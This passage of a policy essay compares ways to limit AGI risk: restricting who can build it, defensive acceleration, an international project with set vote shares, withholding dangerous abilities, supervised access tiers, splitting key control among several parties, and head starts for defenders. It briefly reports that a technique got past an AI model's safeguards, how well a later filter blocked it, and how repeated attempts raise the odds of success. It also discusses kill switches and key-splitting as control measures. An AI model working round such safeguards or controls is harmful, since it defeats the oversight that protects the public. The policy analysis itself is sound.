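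Toner is more hopeful about limiting who can build the most advanced systems, which take huge numbers of chips. A restriction could therefore work while AGI is new but become harder to maintain as AGI gets cheaper to build. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

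The opposite position is to let AI spread widely while investing heavily in defence. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. In *d/acc* (2025) he argues for speeding up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months. People carry air testers that can detect the new virus after a software update, buildings filter their air, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions.

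Buterin thinks this works only if technology is advancing, defensive and decentralised at the same time. If people spread power without improving defence, they remain exposed to attack, and someone may offer protection in return for permanent control. If they improve defence through a central authority, that authority may become the danger. If they stop advancing the technology, anyone who cheats gets ahead.

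Buterin's argument depends on defences being ready in time. He says the best criticism of his original proposal was that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, which would leave too little time to build most of them. He responds by supporting legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI and, if that proves too weak, a way to slow AI down everywhere.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more confident about defence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they note that automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download them, and they became a standard part of cyberdefence. The transition was painful, and teenagers took down major websites, but governments didn't respond to early computer worms by restricting access to the internet.

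Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison is less reassuring about biology. They want to add safeguards at the later steps of an attack, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, but these would need enforcement in many countries. They also admit that governments neglect this work. It takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict an AI company with one order. They warn that a country relying on restriction alone would be unprepared if a breakthrough made models cheap to train.

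Supporters of an international project think several governments can share one AGI without any one of them controlling it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* models its proposal on Intelsat, an international body set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States would found the project with eight allies, including the countries considered essential to the chip supply chain, except Taiwan. Members would ban large training runs outside the project unless the project approved them. Non-members that followed the rules would still get a share of the profits and access to some models.

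The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough for ordinary decisions. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or changing the limits on whose orders it follows, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. The other founders would hold 15 per cent between them, just enough to reach two-thirds with the United States. China could join only as a later member, and even if it bought the entire 23 per cent open to later members, it couldn't block a major decision they all supported.

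This would therefore be an American-led coalition, not a partnership with China. Beijing would probably want to be a founder with an equal vote, which would give both countries a veto and might leave the project unable to decide anything. Forethought tentatively thinks an international project is the best feasible option, but worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. It has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal.

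Delaying AGI for everyone keeps the number of holders at zero while people work on defences and ways to divide control. The United States and China would have to stop themselves as well as others, and someone would have to use the time well. Buterin wants governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. He thinks a year of urgent work could be worth a hundred years of complacency. Plan A's slower approach would also let other developers catch up, so there could be more capable developers when the delay ended.

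### Withholding the dangerous abilities

Developers could lower the risk from each holder by removing a model's most dangerous skills before sharing it. The model loses some useful ability, but Moonshot's removal of hacking material shows how much can remain. Developers may not need an agreement between governments to do this. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) mentions no such agreement behind Moonshot's decision.

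It helps little for one company to withhold an ability from its models if another company releases it, so the United States and China would need common limits on what their companies can release. They might start with biology, where the limits would affect most users the least.

### Supervised access

Supervised access lets many people use an AGI without making them holders. Anthropic already offers one model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the earlier Fable 5 passed certain risky requests to a weaker model.

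This requires users to give up some privacy and independence. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that Anthropic required all traffic to be stored for 30 days and said the weaker model took over in under 5 per cent of sessions. These switches are a small inconvenience for most people but could be a large one for a biologist whose ordinary work looks suspicious. Forrester also warns that monitoring for safety could make users' data visible to governments.

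The safeguards can also fail. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a technique for getting around Fable's safeguards prompted the American export controls of June 2026, and that a new filter blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. If 1 per cent of independent attempts still succeeded, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once, so the supplier would have to notice and ban that person early.

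Each country can supervise its own companies without the other's help, but anyone who disliked the supervision could switch to an equally good open model, so a joint restriction would have to cover those models. Supervised access also doesn't prevent the supplier from seizing power, since the supplier still controls the AGI and can see what customers ask of it.

### Dividing control among several parties

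Governments could make a single AGI harder to seize by requiring several parties to agree before anyone can use it. In Forethought's international project, each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights. A method called secret sharing can split a key into pieces so that a chosen number of them unlocks the model and fewer reveal nothing. The founders could also shut down the project's data centres with kill switches.

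Buterin proposes a similar control for industrial AI chips. The chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed an approval every week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so none of the bodies could keep one country's machines running while stopping the rest.

Dividing control makes paralysis more likely. Suppose each of three keyholders has an independent 10 per cent chance of joining a plot and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing to cooperate. If all three must approve, the plot has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting every key, but there is a 27 per cent chance that someone blocks legitimate use. If any two are enough, both risks are about 2.8 per cent. A government might prefer to require all three keys for a new superintelligence and any two for a system that runs hospitals.

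A country can divide control among its own courts, legislature and agencies without foreign help. Dividing it between Washington and Beijing would need the closest cooperation of any option here, because each would give its rival the power to stop something its own economy depended on. Forethought suggests a milder version that might be easier for the United States to accept, in which each founding member owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. None of these controls would stop a stolen copy running on unregistered chips.

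### A head start for defenders

Anthropic gave defenders a head start with the first version of Mythos and, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, did the same with the successor in collaboration with the US government. Toner suggests using the delay before an ability becomes widespread to train infrastructure operators, build tools for finding and fixing flaws, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. Governments can gain more time by delaying open releases or by forecasting a dangerous ability before any model has it.

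A head start costs money and gives the chosen defenders a temporary monopoly, which some of them could use to attack. Organisations outside the group stay exposed. Toner admits that the approach might fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years.

Each government can help its own defenders first without the other's agreement, but a release in one country can end the defenders' head start in both. If the two governments agreed to warn each other before a lab publishes a model with a new dangerous ability, defenders would have more time. Both would find such an agreement much easier to accept than a ban on open weights.
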